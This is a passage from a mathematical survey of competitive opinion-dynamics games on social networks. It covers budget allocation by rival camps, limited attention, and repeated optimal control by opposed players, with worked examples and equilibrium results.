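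Adding stubborn agents has diminishing returns even when nobody stops listening to them. In the fully connected case with 100 agents on each side, one more agent raises the average opinion by about 0.0025. If the side already has 200 agents against 100, one more raises it by about 0.0011. A player who pays for each agent will stop at some finite number, which depends on how many the rival keeps.

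## Two camps with fixed budgets

The players so far have had a number of agents to place, but most campaigns have a sum of money to divide among people. *Optimal Investment Strategies for Competing Camps in a Social Network* (Dhamal, Ben-Ameur and colleagues, 2017) models this choice as a game between two camps, with opinions +1 and −1. Each camp divides a fixed budget among people whose opinions follow an extended Friedkin–Johnsen model. The +1 camp wants to maximize the sum of final opinions and the −1 camp wants to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum. Neither camp values unspent money.

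In an election where a person with opinion x votes for the +1 camp with probability (1 + x)/2, a higher sum of opinions means more expected votes for that camp.

### How spending enters the model

Call the camp in favour of the bypass A and the camp against it B. A spends a_i on person i, B spends b_i, and person i gives weight p_i to A's campaigning and q_i to B's. The update becomes

x_i(k+1) = θ_i x_i(0) + Σ_j m_ij x_j(k) + p_i a_i − q_i b_i.

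Here m_ij is the weight person i gives person j after setting some aside for i's initial opinion and the two camps. If each person's weights add up to 1, then m_ij = (1 − θ_i − p_i − q_i) w_ij, which is the usual influence matrix entry w_ij scaled down.

A's spending adds p_i a_i to person i's opinion in every round, whether that person supports the road or opposes it, whereas a stubborn agent's pull depends on the listener's opinion. Spending also doesn't change the weights m_ij, so a person who gets leaflets from both camps still listens to friends as much as before. Most of what follows depends on these two assumptions.

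### The value of a push

Suppose person j receives a steady push of one unit. The push raises j's own opinion by one unit, and it also reaches everyone who listens to j, because a listener i now receives a steady push of m_ij. The effect on the sum of final opinions, which is the influence centrality r_j, therefore satisfies

r_j = 1 + Σ_i m_ij r_i.

These equations have exactly one solution if everyone gives some weight to things outside the conversation, so that each person's weights on others add up to less than 1. In matrix form, the entries of r are the column sums of (I − M)⁻¹, where M is the matrix of the m_ij.

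Because the model is linear, the effects of separate pushes add up. Each person receives three of them from outside the conversation: the initial opinion, A's spending and B's spending. The sum of final opinions is therefore

Σ r_i θ_i x_i(0) + Σ r_i p_i a_i − Σ r_i q_i b_i.

In the earlier random walk, where m_kj is the probability of moving from person k to person j, r_i is the expected total number of visits to person i when one walk starts from each person. Dhamal and colleagues also relate r to Katz centrality, an older measure that counts all chains of ties leading to a person and gives longer chains less weight.

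### Why each camp can ignore the other

A controls only the middle term of the sum, which does not depend on B's choices. Each camp's best plan is therefore the same whatever the other does, so any pair of best plans is a Nash equilibrium. The order of moves does not matter, nor does whether either camp knows the other's budget. Initial opinions only add a constant to the sum, so they do not affect either camp's choice.

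In the line of three people, let each end person give weight 0.5 to the centre, and let the centre give 0.25 to each end. Everyone gives 0.1 to each camp and keeps the remaining 0.3 for their initial opinion. Then

r₁ = 1 + 0.25 r₂
r₂ = 1 + 0.5 r₁ + 0.5 r₃
r₃ = 1 + 0.25 r₂

and the solution is r = (5/3, 8/3, 5/3). The values are the same as in the earlier line with θ = 1/2, because people give each other the same weights as before. They also agree with the random walk. Every walk moves on with probability 1/2 at each step, so it visits two people on average, and the three walks make six visits, of which the centre gets 8/3.

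One unit of money spent on the centre moves the sum of final opinions by 0.1 × 8/3, or about 0.267, compared with about 0.167 for an end, so both camps choose the centre. With equal budgets, their effects cancel in every round, and opinions end where they would have without a campaign. If the initial opinions are (1, 0, 0), the final ones are (0.35, 0.10, 0.05), with a sum of 0.5.

However, either camp would do worse if it stopped spending. With budgets of one unit each, the sum would rise to 0.767 if B spent nothing, and to 0.6 if B spent its unit on an end person instead.

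The same plan works for a camp that wants to maximise what its rival must spend to turn the average opinion in the rival's favour, a problem Dhamal and colleagues consider. In the line, after A has spent one unit on the centre, B needs 0.767/0.267, or about 2.9 units, to bring the sum down to zero. A cannot make B spend more by using its unit on anyone else. Initial opinions account for almost two of the 2.9 units, but they do not change whom A should target.

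*Optimal Multiphase Investment Strategies for Influencing Opinions in a Social Network* lets the camps split their budgets between two phases and makes a camp's influence on a person depend on that person's initial opinion. Under reasonable assumptions, equilibria still exist in this setting and can be found in polynomial time.

### Concentrating and spreading

With no limit on spending per person, each camp should spend its whole budget on one person. A should choose the person with the largest r_i p_i, and B the person with the largest r_i q_i. These can be different people, for instance if the best-connected resident refuses to open the door to B.

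Dhamal and colleagues also allow negative weights for people who distrust each other. A person whom many others distrust can have a negative r_i, and a camp should then spend nothing on them, because winning them over would push their listeners toward the other camp.

If everyone starts at 0, B has no budget and A spends all ten of its units on one person, the centre of the line ends at 4/3, which is more strongly in favour of the road than the campaign itself. A value of 4/3 may be acceptable if the number stands for a donation, but it cannot be turned into a probability of voting. Capping each camp's spending at one unit per person keeps all opinions between −1 and +1.

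Under such a cap, a camp should spend one unit on each person in descending order of r_i p_i until its budget runs out. With 2.5 units, A would spend one on the centre, one on an end and the remaining half on the other end. This raises the sum by about 0.517, compared with 0.667 without the cap.

A cap on how much each camp can spend on one person can help either camp. It hurts a camp that has one outstanding target and more than one unit to spend, but it hardly matters to a camp whose targets are all about equally good. The camps still plan independently because each has its own cap. If they shared a cap on their combined spending per person, the first camp to spend could use it up.

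The returns on spending may also diminish, as when a tenth leaflet persuades less than the first. Dhamal and colleagues replace the push p_i a_i with p_i a_i^(1/t), where t = 1 is the linear case and a larger t means that returns fall off faster. At the best plan, the last bit of money must bring the same gain from everyone, or else the camp could do better by moving some of it. The gain from the last bit spent on person i is r_i p_i a_i^(1/t − 1)/t. Setting these gains equal gives

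a_i proportional to (r_i p_i)^(t/(t−1)).

In the line, the values of r_i p_i stand in the ratio 5 : 8 : 5, so the budget divides as follows.

| t | Share for the centre | Share for each end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 100% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 98.9% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 56.1% | 21.9% |
| 5 | 47.4% | 26.3% |
| Very large | 44.4% | 27.8% |

Dhamal and colleagues connect the choice between linear and diminishing returns to fairness. Under linear returns, the person with the highest r_i p_i receives all the attention, even if someone else's is only slightly lower. Under diminishing returns, people with nearly equal r_i p_i receive nearly equal attention.

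Diminishing returns also reduce the loss from a poor allocation. With t = 2 and a budget of one unit, the best plan raises the sum by 0.356, an even split by 0.346, and putting everything on the centre by only 0.267. A campaign that doesn't know who listens to whom would therefore lose less than 3% of the possible effect by splitting its budget evenly.

If there is also a cap on spending per person, the camp can start from the uncapped plan. If that plan puts anyone above the cap, the camp gives the person with the highest r_i p_i the capped amount and divides the rest among the others by the same formula, repeating this until no one is above the cap. With two units, t = 2 and a cap of 1, the formula would put 1.12 on the centre, so the centre gets 1 and each end gets 0.5.

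### When it does not matter whom a camp targets

In the line, the centre is the best target partly because everyone gives the camps the same weight, 0.1, even though the centre splits its attention between two contacts. Under another common assumption about weights, the centre loses its advantage completely.

Suppose all ties run both ways, and a person with d_i contacts gives the same weight, 1/(α + d_i), to every contact, to each camp and to their own initial opinion. Dhamal and colleagues prove that r_i p_i equals 1/α for every person in every such network. Any plan that spends the whole budget is therefore optimal, including a random one.

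The proof takes two lines. The equation for r becomes

r_i = 1 + (sum of r_j/(α + d_j) over person i's contacts j).

If r_i = γ(α + d_i) for some constant γ, each contact contributes γ. The equation becomes γ(α + d_i) = 1 + γ d_i, which holds when γ = 1/α. Multiplying r_i by the weight 1/(α + d_i) then gives 1/α.

A popular person's greater influence and more divided attention nearly cancelled on the well-mixed networks discussed earlier, and with these weights they cancel exactly. The total weight a person gives out is (d_i + 3)/(α + d_i), which is at most 1 only if α ≥ 3. Setting α = 3 gives the *weighted cascade* model, a common way to assign weights in network studies. In the line, this gives r = (4/3, 5/3, 4/3) and weights of 1/4, 1/5 and 1/4 on each camp, so a unit of money is worth 1/3 whichever person it is spent on.

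Whether a campaign should target the best-connected person therefore depends on how much attention well-connected people give to campaigners, which a map of who knows whom does not show.

### When attention is limited

The camps could plan independently because A's spending did not make anyone less receptive to B. If a person has only so much attention, A's spending reduces B's share of it, so each camp's best plan depends on the other's. *Multiagent Social Influence* (Tumu, Vasile and colleagues, 2025) includes this limit in its *Social Influence Game*, which allows any number of players, each with a fixed opinion and a budget of influence. The people in the network follow DeGroot averaging.

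A player's spending on a person becomes an extra weight in that person's row of the influence matrix. The row now adds up to more than 1, so the model divides every weight in it by the new total. Take a person who listens only to themselves, with weight 1, and to two players at +1 and −1 who spend a and b. Their final opinion satisfies

x = (x + a − b)/(1 + a + b), which gives x = (a − b)/(a + b).

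Only the ratio of the two amounts affects the person's final opinion, so doubling both does not change it. Without a rival, any positive amount eventually wins the person over completely, as a lone stubborn agent would. Tumu and colleagues count only the final opinions, so slow convergence does not reduce their players' payoffs.

The value of further spending now depends on how much the rival has spent. Extra money from A raises x at the rate 2b/(a + b)², which for a given a is highest when b = a. This is because people the rival has neglected are already won, and people on whom the rival has spent heavily are hard to move.

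Suppose two residents listen only to themselves and the campaigns, and each campaign has one unit to spend. If B spends 0.9 on the first resident and 0.1 on the second, A's best response is to spend 0.6 and 0.4. The residents' opinions end at −0.2 and 0.6, which sum to 0.4. An even split would give A 0.381, and copying B would give zero. If B splits its budget evenly, A's best response is also an even split, and this pair of plans is the Nash equilibrium. In the game of Dhamal and colleagues, A's best plan does not depend on B's.

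On a larger network, heavy spending on a person also makes them listen less to their neighbours, so opinions from elsewhere pass through them less easily. Each allocation therefore changes how far the influence of every other allocation spreads. This makes finding a best response a non-convex problem, so a plan can beat all similar plans and still be far from the best. Tumu and colleagues prove that the problem is a difference-of-convex program, a class for which specialised algorithms exist. Those algorithms did not perform very well in their tests, so they wrote their own.

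The *Iterated Linear* solver holds fixed the totals by which the model divides each row. This gives a unit spent on a given person a constant value, as in the game of Dhamal and colleagues, and makes the problem linear and easy to solve. The solver moves the plan a small step towards the linear solution, updates the totals and repeats. It finds a plan that small changes cannot improve, but that plan may not be the best one overall.

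Tumu and colleagues tested the method on random networks of 10 to 1,000 people, against opponents who allocated their budgets at random. Its average improvement over a random plan was 0.425, compared with 0.454 for a standard nonlinear solver, a gap of just under 7%. It ran more than ten times faster than the nonlinear solver. The general difference-of-convex solver reached 0.369.

The 7% average covers only networks of up to 100 people, because the nonlinear solver found no solution for any larger network within the 2,000-second time limit. There is therefore no comparison for the fast solver's plans on larger networks.

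### Where the money goes on simple networks

Tumu and colleagues also examined how the solver's plans divided the budget on 100 random networks of 100 people each. Spending was roughly the same for most people and rose steeply for the most central tenth, as measured by *eigenvector centrality*, which gives a person a high score if people with high scores are tied to them. Dividing the budget in proportion to this score did worse than the solver's plan, with an objective value of 0.423 against 0.500.

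The pattern is clearer in three small networks where two players act at random and the solver chooses the plan of a third player with a budget of 1. In a star, where everyone is tied to one central person, the solver spends the whole budget on that person. It does the same in a three-person network whose central person trusts the other two unequally.

The last network has a group of five people who all know each other, a group of three who all know each other, and one person who is the only bridge between the groups. Most of the budget goes to the larger group, and the rest goes to the member of the smaller group who knows the bridge. The bridge gets nothing, so a plan that simply targeted that person would have been wrong.

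These plans are best responses to opponents who play at random, so they are not equilibrium plans, although the paper introduces them that way. A competent rival would also concentrate its budget on the centre of the star, and the best response could then be to spend elsewhere.

In tests with budgets from 0.0001 to 10, the gain from careful planning grew up to a budget of 0.1 and then fell. One reason is that the opponents' budgets grew as well. When all the players spend a lot, people listen mostly to the players, and the network connecting people to each other matters less. Tumu and colleagues report in one place that a larger network weakens the players' effect and in another that it strengthens it.

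### One link each

*Strategic Influence in Social Networks* (Grabisch, Mandel and colleagues, 2018) earlier studied a simpler contest with the same kind of limited attention. Two players with opposite opinions each form a link with just one person, and everybody then averages opinions as in the DeGroot model. A player's *impact* is the weight its opinion carries relative to that of an ordinary contact. Because players cannot split their budgets, a *pure* equilibrium, in which both make a definite choice, may not exist. Whether one exists depends on the network and on how evenly matched the players are.

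Suppose the line of three people now has no stubbornness and no attention set aside for the camps. If both players have impact 1, it is an equilibrium for both to target the centre, and the average opinion is 0. If one player moved to an end, two of the three people would finish with opinions of magnitude 1/3 on the rival's side, leaving the rival ahead.

If A's impact rises to 3 and both players target the centre, everyone ends at +1/2 and the sum is 1.5. B can cut the sum to 9/7, about 1.29, by moving to an end. But if A knew which end, it would follow B there and bring the sum back to 1.5, and B would then want to move again. A, the stronger player, always wants to share B's target, while B always wants a different one, so no pair of definite choices is stable.

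The game has a stable outcome in which A stays at the centre and B tosses a coin to choose between the two ends. If A instead tried to guess B's end, the sum would be 1.5 half the time and 0.6 the other half, an average of 1.05, which is worse for A than 1.29. Equilibria with random choices like this are called *mixed*. Grabisch and colleagues find that only mixed equilibria remain when impacts are uneven. On the line of three, however, the centre remains a pure equilibrium until A's impact exceeds twice B's.

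For equal impacts, Rusinowska and Taalaibekova (2018), in *Opinion formation and targeting when persuaders have extreme and centrist opinions*, restate the condition under which both players target the same person i. For every other person k it must hold that

B_i − B_k ≥ (n/L)(h_i − h_k),

where n is the number of people and L is the impact. B_i is the expected number of people whose random walk, moving from listener to listened-to, meets i before k, and B_k is the reverse. Grabisch and colleagues call this property *intermediacy*. The number h_i measures how hard person i is to influence. It is the number of people i listens to, multiplied by the chance that a walk leaving i reaches k before it returns.

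If i is the centre of the line and k is an end, B_i is 2, B_k is 1 and both h values are 1, so the condition holds. If players have little impact or the population is large, the right-hand side dominates, and they should look for people who are easy to influence. Players with a large impact should look for people whom others hear first.

A directed circle, in which everyone listens only to the next person, has no pure equilibrium where both players target the same person. Everyone is equally easy to influence, and either player can do better by switching to the one person who listens to the shared target, because all the others then hear that player first.

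How strong a rival must be before the weaker player should leave the centre depends on the network. Comola, Rusinowska and Villeval (2024), in *Competing for Influence in Networks through Strategic Targeting*, worked this out for several five-person networks while preparing a laboratory experiment. They kept the rival on the centre and raised its impact from 1 to 5 in whole steps. On a line, the other player should leave once the rival is twice as strong, but on a star only once the rival is five times as strong.

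Rusinowska and Taalaibekova add a third player whose opinion lies halfway between the other two. If all three target the same person, everyone in the network ends up with the average of the players' opinions, weighted by impact, so the centrist pulls the result towards the middle and helps the weaker of the two extreme players. The third player also makes sharing a target less attractive for everyone. When the three have equal and very large impact, they can all target the same person in equilibrium only if that person has at least twice the intermediacy of any alternative. Three equal players therefore cannot share a target in equilibrium in a network where everyone's position is identical, although two can.

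Letting players change targets over time can also produce a pure equilibrium. *Dynamic competition over social networks* (Mandel and Venel, 2020) shows this for some networks that have none when targets are fixed.

### Buying initial opinions

In all these games the players keep talking while people discuss. Christia, Curry and colleagues, in *Scalable Equilibrium Computation in Multi-agent Influence Games on Networks*, let them act only beforehand. Each person starts with a share of support for every player, and the shares add up to 1. If player k spends b_ik on person i, that person's initial support for k changes from s_ik to

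(s_ik + b_ik)/(1 + total spending on i by all players).

The Friedkin–Johnsen process then runs with these new initial opinions and no further spending.

The timing makes the game much easier to solve because spending no longer changes how much weight people give one another's opinions, so the matrix V that turns initial opinions into final ones stays fixed. Attention is still limited, so the rivals' plans interact. If players care about total support, the game becomes a separate contest over each person, with that person's column total in V as the prize. Each player's payoff has diminishing returns in its own spending and is convex in the rivals' spending.

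Christia and colleagues use these properties to prove that a pure equilibrium exists when the players' payoffs always add up to the same total and each payoff is a non-decreasing, convex function of that player's final support. The equilibrium is unique if payoffs are also continuous and strictly increasing and everyone starts with some support for every player. When payoffs are linear, an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. Players who repeat the game and learn from experience also reach it on average, provided that in the long run they do as well as their best fixed plan would have.

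On the line of three, two competing players spend on the ends as well as the centre once their budgets are large enough. Suppose θ = 1/2 for everyone, which gives column totals of 5/6, 4/3 and 5/6, and the players have equal budgets and equal initial support everywhere. Up to a budget of 0.3 each, both spend everything on the centre. With a budget of 1, each spends about 0.61 on the centre and 0.19 on each end. Under the linear push of Dhamal and colleagues, the ends would get nothing at any budget.

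Initial opinions now affect the plan, because a player has less to gain from a person who already supports that player. Christia and colleagues computed two-player equilibria on random networks of 1,000 and 10,000 people, with one budget five times the other. The plans reflected both the network's structure and the initial opinions to some extent. The calculations ran on a laptop, which shows that equilibria of this size can be computed, but not that real campaigns play them.

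Chitiva and Venel (2024), in *Continuous Social Networks*, replace the finite set of people with a continuum, which makes very large populations easier to handle. They prove that a game between two lobbies has an equilibrium if each lobby chooses from a convex, compact set of plans and the rule that turns spending into opinions is continuous and suitably curved. An equilibrium of the continuous game is also nearly an equilibrium when the population consists of many small communities.

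One of their rules connects the models in this section. If a and b are the lobbies' spending on a person with initial opinion x₀, the new opinion is

(a − b + s x₀)/(a + b + s),

where a larger s means that the person is harder to sway. With s = 0 this is the (a − b)/(a + b) of the Social Influence Game, and with s = 1 it is the seeding rule of Christia and colleagues for two players.

When spending is small compared with s and the person starts at 0, the rule is close to (a − b)/s, a linear push like that of Dhamal and colleagues. Take s = 1 and x₀ = 0. If A has spent 0.1 on the person, further spending by A raises the opinion at a rate of about 0.83, whether B has spent nothing or 0.1. If A has spent 1, the rate is 0.25 when B has spent nothing and 0.33 when B has also spent 1. Two small campaigns among firmly opinionated people can therefore plan almost independently, but each must account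 for the other's spending as budgets grow.

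## Repeated control by opposed players

In the budget games, each camp fixes its plan before people start talking, but a real campaign can change next week's message after seeing this week's polls. Gentil and Bhaya analyse a contest with this kind of feedback on a Friedkin–Johnsen network. In every round, each player sees the current opinions, chooses how hard and in which direction to push, and is penalised for both its effort and the distance between opinions and its goal. An earlier paper, *Opinion dynamic games under one step ahead optimal control*, already had players who know the current opinions but nothing about one another. Its convergence theorems assumed that no two players push the same person, an assumption Gentil and Bhaya drop in their 2026 analysis.

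### One round of the game

Let z_i be the opinion person i would hold next round if nobody pushed, as the Friedkin–Johnsen update gives it. Player m chooses one number, u_m, which may be positive or negative. The number b_im is player m's *reach* to person i, meaning how far one unit of that player's push moves the person. The new opinion is

x_i(k+1) = z_i + Σ_m b_im u_m.

Player m has a goal g_mi for each person and tries to minimise

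J_m = Σ_i (x_i(k+1) − g_mi)² + γ_m u_m²,

where γ_m > 0 is the *effort penalty*. There is no budget, and pushes can be of any size, so opinions can leave their original range.

As in the game of Dhamal and colleagues, a player's influence adds directly to an opinion. In their game, each camp could choose its strategy without considering the other's, because every unit of opinion change had the same value. Here, a player's cost grows with the square of the distance between opinions and the player's goal. Influence is therefore worth more when the rival has moved opinions far from that goal, so each player's best response depends on what the other does.

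### The smallest case

Take one person whose initial and current opinions are both 0. Player 1 wants +1, player 2 wants −1, both have reach 1, and both have an effort penalty of 1. The new opinion is u₁ + u₂, so player 1 pays (u₁ + u₂ − 1)² + u₁². Setting the derivative to zero, and doing the same for player 2, gives the best responses

u₁ = (1 − u₂)/2, u₂ = (−1 − u₁)/2.

The only solution is u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1. The pushes cancel, so the person stays at 0. Each player's loss is 1 for the distance plus 1 for the effort, which makes the total loss 4. If neither had acted, the person would also have stayed at 0, and the total loss would have been 2.

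Neither player can lower its own cost by changing its push alone. If player 1 stopped pushing, the opinion would fall to −1 and player 1's cost would rise from 2 to 4. An agreement to do nothing would not last, because player 1's best response to an idle rival is to push by 1/2, which cuts its own cost from 1 to 0.5 and raises the rival's from 1 to 2.25.

Lowering the penalty on effort raises the players' total cost without moving the person's opinion. With a common penalty γ, the equilibrium pushes are 1/γ and −1/γ, which cancel out, and the total cost is 2 + 2/γ. At γ = 0.1, each player pushes with a force of 10 and the total cost is 22.

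### Why the equilibrium is unique

In player m's cost, some of the terms containing u_m depend on u_m alone, and the rest are products 2 c_mj u_m u_j, one for each rival j, where c_mj = Σ_i b_im b_ij measures how far the two players' reach overlaps. Player j's cost contains the same product because c_mj = c_jm. A single function Φ can therefore combine all the players' terms, counting each product once. When one player changes its push and the others keep theirs, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. This makes Φ an *exact potential* and the game an *exact potential game*.

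For the one person above,

Φ = 2u₁² + 2u₁u₂ + 2u₂² − 2u₁ + 2u₂.

The table follows the players as they take turns choosing best responses, starting from no pushes.

| Pushes (u₁, u₂) | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | Total cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1/2, 0) | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.75 | −0.5 |
| (1/2, −3/4) | 1.81 | 1.13 | 2.94 | −1.63 |
| (1, −1), the equilibrium | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

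The potential Φ falls with every move while the total cost rises. Φ reflects each mover's gain but not the harm to the rival, so its minimum can be bad for the players as a group.

A positive effort penalty for every player guarantees that the function Φ curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, so it has one lowest point. At that point, no player can gain by changing alone. The curvature depends only on the players' reach and effort penalties. Their goals appear only in terms that are linear in the pushes, so changing the goals moves the lowest point without changing the shape of Φ. The equilibrium in each round is therefore unique, however sharply the players disagree.

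Without an effort penalty, the argument fails. In the one-person case, player 1 would want the pushes to sum to 1 and player 2 would want them to sum to −1, so no equilibrium would exist.

### Three ways of reaching the equilibrium

Gentil and Bhaya compare three ways players might arrive at these pushes. In *exact* play, they use the solution of the equilibrium equations in every round, which requires someone to know every player's goals, reach and penalty. In *simultaneous* play, each player responds to the others' previous pushes. In *sequential* play, the players respond in a fixed order, each using the newest pushes of those who have already moved.

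Suppose first that opinions stay fixed while the players repeatedly adjust their pushes. In the one-person case, simultaneous play from zero gives pushes of ±1/2, ±3/4, ±7/8 and so on, halving the distance to the equilibrium each time. Sequential play gives 1/2, −3/4, 7/8, −15/16.

Sequential play always converges when opinions are frozen, for any number of players, because each response lowers Φ and Φ has one lowest point. Simultaneous play always converges with two players. With three or more it can fail to converge, because each player corrects for the combined error of all the others, so together they overshoot. It does converge whenever each player's penalty plus its squared reach exceeds its total overlap with the others.

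### When the opinions move too

Real opinions change while the players are still adjusting. If players respond only once per round, the influence they exert and the opinions change together, so the convergence of adjustments rehearsed before play no longer determines the outcome.

Gentil and Bhaya give an example with three people and three players. Nobody is stubborn, and the influence matrix has rows (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Each player reaches every person with strength 1, and all players have the same penalty γ.

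With opinions frozen, if the players' combined push is one unit too high, their next combined push is 6/(3 + γ) units too low, so the error shrinks only if γ is above 3. With opinions moving, the threshold rises to 7.5 because the players correct for the same mistake twice. They correct once because the excessive push has already raised everybody's opinion, and again because they expect their rivals to repeat it.

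A penalty of 6 lies between the two thresholds. Suppose play starts at equilibrium and one combined push is a unit too high. With frozen opinions, the errors in the following combined pushes are −0.67, 0.44 and −0.30, and they die out. With moving opinions, everyone's deviation from equilibrium goes from 1 to −0.67, then 1.11, −1.19 and 1.53, and the swings keep growing. Sequential play converges for every positive penalty in this example, and at a penalty of 6 a disturbance eventually shrinks by about half per round.

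The opposite can also happen. In a second example, three players with a penalty of 1/2 all push one person, who listens only to a second person, who in turn listens partly to the first. Simultaneous play diverges if opinions are frozen but converges if they move. Part of each push returns through the second person two rounds later, when the players' errors are back on the same side, and this dampens the oscillation.

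Repeated control can also be unstable with only two players when opinions evolve. Gentil and Bhaya, in *Comparison of Control Strategies for Opinion Dynamics Models*, simulate two people who each adopt the average of both opinions. Two players with goals 0.9 and 0.3 push the same person, each assuming that the other will repeat its last push. Within 30 rounds the opinions swing by tens of thousands. Working through the equations for this case shows that the swings die out only if the players' common penalty is above 1/2. Below that, both players can end up far from their goals, even if those goals are fairly similar, because each reacts to the other's previous push.

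Exact play avoids these overcorrections and is stable under some conditions. If the network settles by itself, opinions also settle under exact play when the effort penalties are high enough. The same holds on a connected network without stubbornness whose averaging reaches consensus, provided that no player's push moves anyone in the wrong direction. High penalties slow the process, however. Gentil and Bhaya put two players with unequal reach on the three-person network above. In the long run, a disturbance keeps about 30% of its size from one round to the next at a penalty of 1, 81% at a penalty of 10 and 98% at a penalty of 100.

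### The price of competition

The price of competition, the ratio of the equilibrium cost to the lowest joint cost, is 4/2 = 2 in the one-person case and 1 + 1/γ for a general penalty γ. It therefore grows without limit as γ approaches 0, unlike the ratio that Bindel and colleagues bound by 9/8 on undirected networks.

Gentil and Bhaya measure how much competition raises the total cost on the same three-person network. Player 1 reaches the three people with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and player 2 with 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Player 1 wants the first person's opinion at 1 and the others at 0, while player 2 wants the third person's at 1 and the others at 0. Both penalties are 1. Once opinions have settled under exact play, the total cost per round is 1.576. A planner who started the round from the same opinions and chose both pushes could reduce it to 1.349. Competition therefore raises the total cost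 by a factor of 1.168, or about 17%.

Almost none of this loss is wasted effort, whereas in the one-person case all of it was. The opinions settle at about 0.60, 0.53 and 0.49, and the players hold them there with small pushes of about +0.04 and −0.03. Both players want the middle person at 0, yet that person stays near 0.53. A planner would make both players push downwards, by about 0.11 and 0.16. Neither player does so alone, because a downward push would also move the one person that player wants at 1 further from 1.

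The settled opinions lie 0.535 from the midpoint of the two players' goals, (0.5, 0, 0.5). Part of this distance would remain even if the players cooperated to reach the midpoint. With fixed reach, two players can steer the three opinions only within a plane, and the closest point of that plane is 0.401 from the midpoint.

The ratio of 1.168 was computed for one network, one set of goals and one state of opinion, and it compares only a single round. A planner who ran the campaign from the start would bring opinions to a different steady state, 0.372 away from the competitive one, and the ratio does not measure the value of reaching it.

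### Where conflict does the most damage

Gentil and Bhaya use the same network to test whether rivals do most harm when they fight over the best-connected person. At first, both players want everyone's opinion at 0.5, and everyone is already there. Then they disagree about a single person, whom one player wants at 1 and the other at 0. A planner would do nothing, because 0.5 is the best compromise, and the total cost would be 0.5, but competing players still exert influence.

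| Person in dispute | Centrality | How far the settled opinions move | Extra cost of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.239 | 0.346 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.318 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.326 | 0.340 | 0.183 |

Centrality here is what French called social power, a person's weight in the consensus reached without players. Opinions move least and the cost is lowest when the players compete over person 2, who is by far the most central. Both the movement and the cost are highest when they compete over person 1, the least central.

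This happens because a player acts on its goal for a person in proportion to its reach to that person, so a disagreement about someone matters only to the extent that the players can reach them. Player 1 reaches person 1 with full strength, whereas the players reach person 2 with strengths of 0.5 and 0.8. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing the players' reach and penalties as well as the network. The differences in the table are modest, at most 13% in the extra cost, and the result could be different in a network where the players reached everyone equally.

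### Choosing whom to push

So far each player's reach has been fixed. *Sparse One-Step-Ahead Optimal Control of Time-Varying Affine Opinion Networks* (Gentil and Bhaya, 2026) also lets each player choose a few people to push in every round, all with the same force.

For a single player the best choice is easy to find. Call the difference between a person's goal and the opinion they would otherwise hold their *gap*. If the player pushes s people, the best force is the sum of their gaps divided by s + γ, and it lowers the cost by

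(sum of the gaps)² / (s + γ).

For a given s, the best group is therefore either the s people with the highest gaps or the s with the lowest, so it can be found by sorting the gaps and comparing these groups. With γ = 0.5 and gaps of 1, 0.8 and −0.9, pushing the first two people lowers the cost by 1.30, while pushing the first alone lowers it by 0.67. If the second gap were only 0.2, pushing both would lower the cost by only 0.58, because the same push would overshoot the second person's goal. A player may thus do best to leave some slots empty.

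With several players, the game still has an exact potential, so at least one pure-strategy Nash equilibrium exists for any state of opinion. There may now be more than one, and Gentil and Bhaya do not claim that opinions settle when the players repeat the game.

In a simulation on a network of ten people, two players have goals of +0.5 and −0.5. Each player may push up to two people from its own list of five, and only one person is on both lists.

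| How the players choose | Total cost | Effort | Average number of people both push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each assumes the rival does nothing | 146.2 | 34.4 | 0.03 |
| Exact equilibrium | 174.4 | 89.0 | 1.00 |
| A planner chooses for both | 107.0 | 26.9 | 0.00 |

At the equilibrium both players push the shared person in every round, repeating the one-person deadlock inside a larger network. Players who ignored each other almost never pushed that person in the same round, and their total cost was 16% lower. Equilibrium play also had the higher total cost in all ten further networks that Gentil and Bhaya generated. They compare each round of equilibrium play with what a planner would do from the same opinions, and attribute 60% of the loss to whom the players push and 40% to how hard they push.

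### Planning over a whole horizon

In all of these games the players look only one round ahead. Gentil and Bhaya chose this to keep the calculations simple, but a short-sighted player can do harm even without a rival. In one of their examples, three people with no stubbornness are connected in a line, and their opinions swing forever if left alone. If one player reaches only two of them and makes the best possible push every round, the swings grow at every finite penalty, by nearly 10% per round when the penalty is 0.1.

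Foresight causes a different problem when the players are rivals. The earlier example had a single person at 0 and players with goals of ±1 and penalties of 1. Here the game lasts two rounds and the person has no stubbornness, so a push in round one carries over in full to round two.

| How the players plan | Pushes in round 1 | Pushes in round 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | 0 | 0 | 4 |
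| One round ahead | ±1 | ±1 | 8 |
| Both rounds, free to react in round 2 | ±5/3 | ±1 | 11.6 |
| Both rounds, committed in advance | ±2 | ±1 | 14 |

Players who plan ahead push harder at the start because an early push benefits them in both rounds, but since both do this, the person still does not move. The last two rows show the standard equilibrium concepts for games over time. In an *open-loop* equilibrium, players commit to a whole schedule in advance. In a *feedback* equilibrium, they choose a rule that responds to current opinions. Feedback players push less in round one than open-loop players because they foresee that the rival will undo a third of any gain in round two. If the person were fully stubborn (θ = 1), nothing would carry over, and all three kinds of player would push by ±1 in both rounds.

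One finds a feedback equilibrium by solving the last round first and working backwards with the *Bellman equation*, which adds the cost of the present round to the cost of all later rounds. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics in Scale-Free Networks with Strategic Influence*, Kareeva computes such equilibria for two players over ten rounds on Friedkin–Johnsen networks of 100 people. The networks are scale-free, so a few people have very many ties. Initial opinions are random between 0 and 1, the players' target opinions are 0 and 0.4 respectively, and people trust the first player somewhat more. As stubbornness falls, the average final opinion moves towards the first player's target and opinions become more alike. The second player usually has the lower cost because its target is close to where people start, but it has the higher cost when people have very little stubbornness. The number of ties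 per person hardly changes the results.

In *Opinion Dynamics Control and Consensus in a Social Network*, Wang, Mazalov and Gao (2021) solve a game of this type in closed form. A single player brings the network to a consensus. With two players, the network does not reach consensus, but its average opinion converges, and the equilibrium depends only on that average. *Opinion dynamics control in a social network with a communication structure* extends the method to networks with any pattern of ties, but gives an analytical solution only for the symmetric case.

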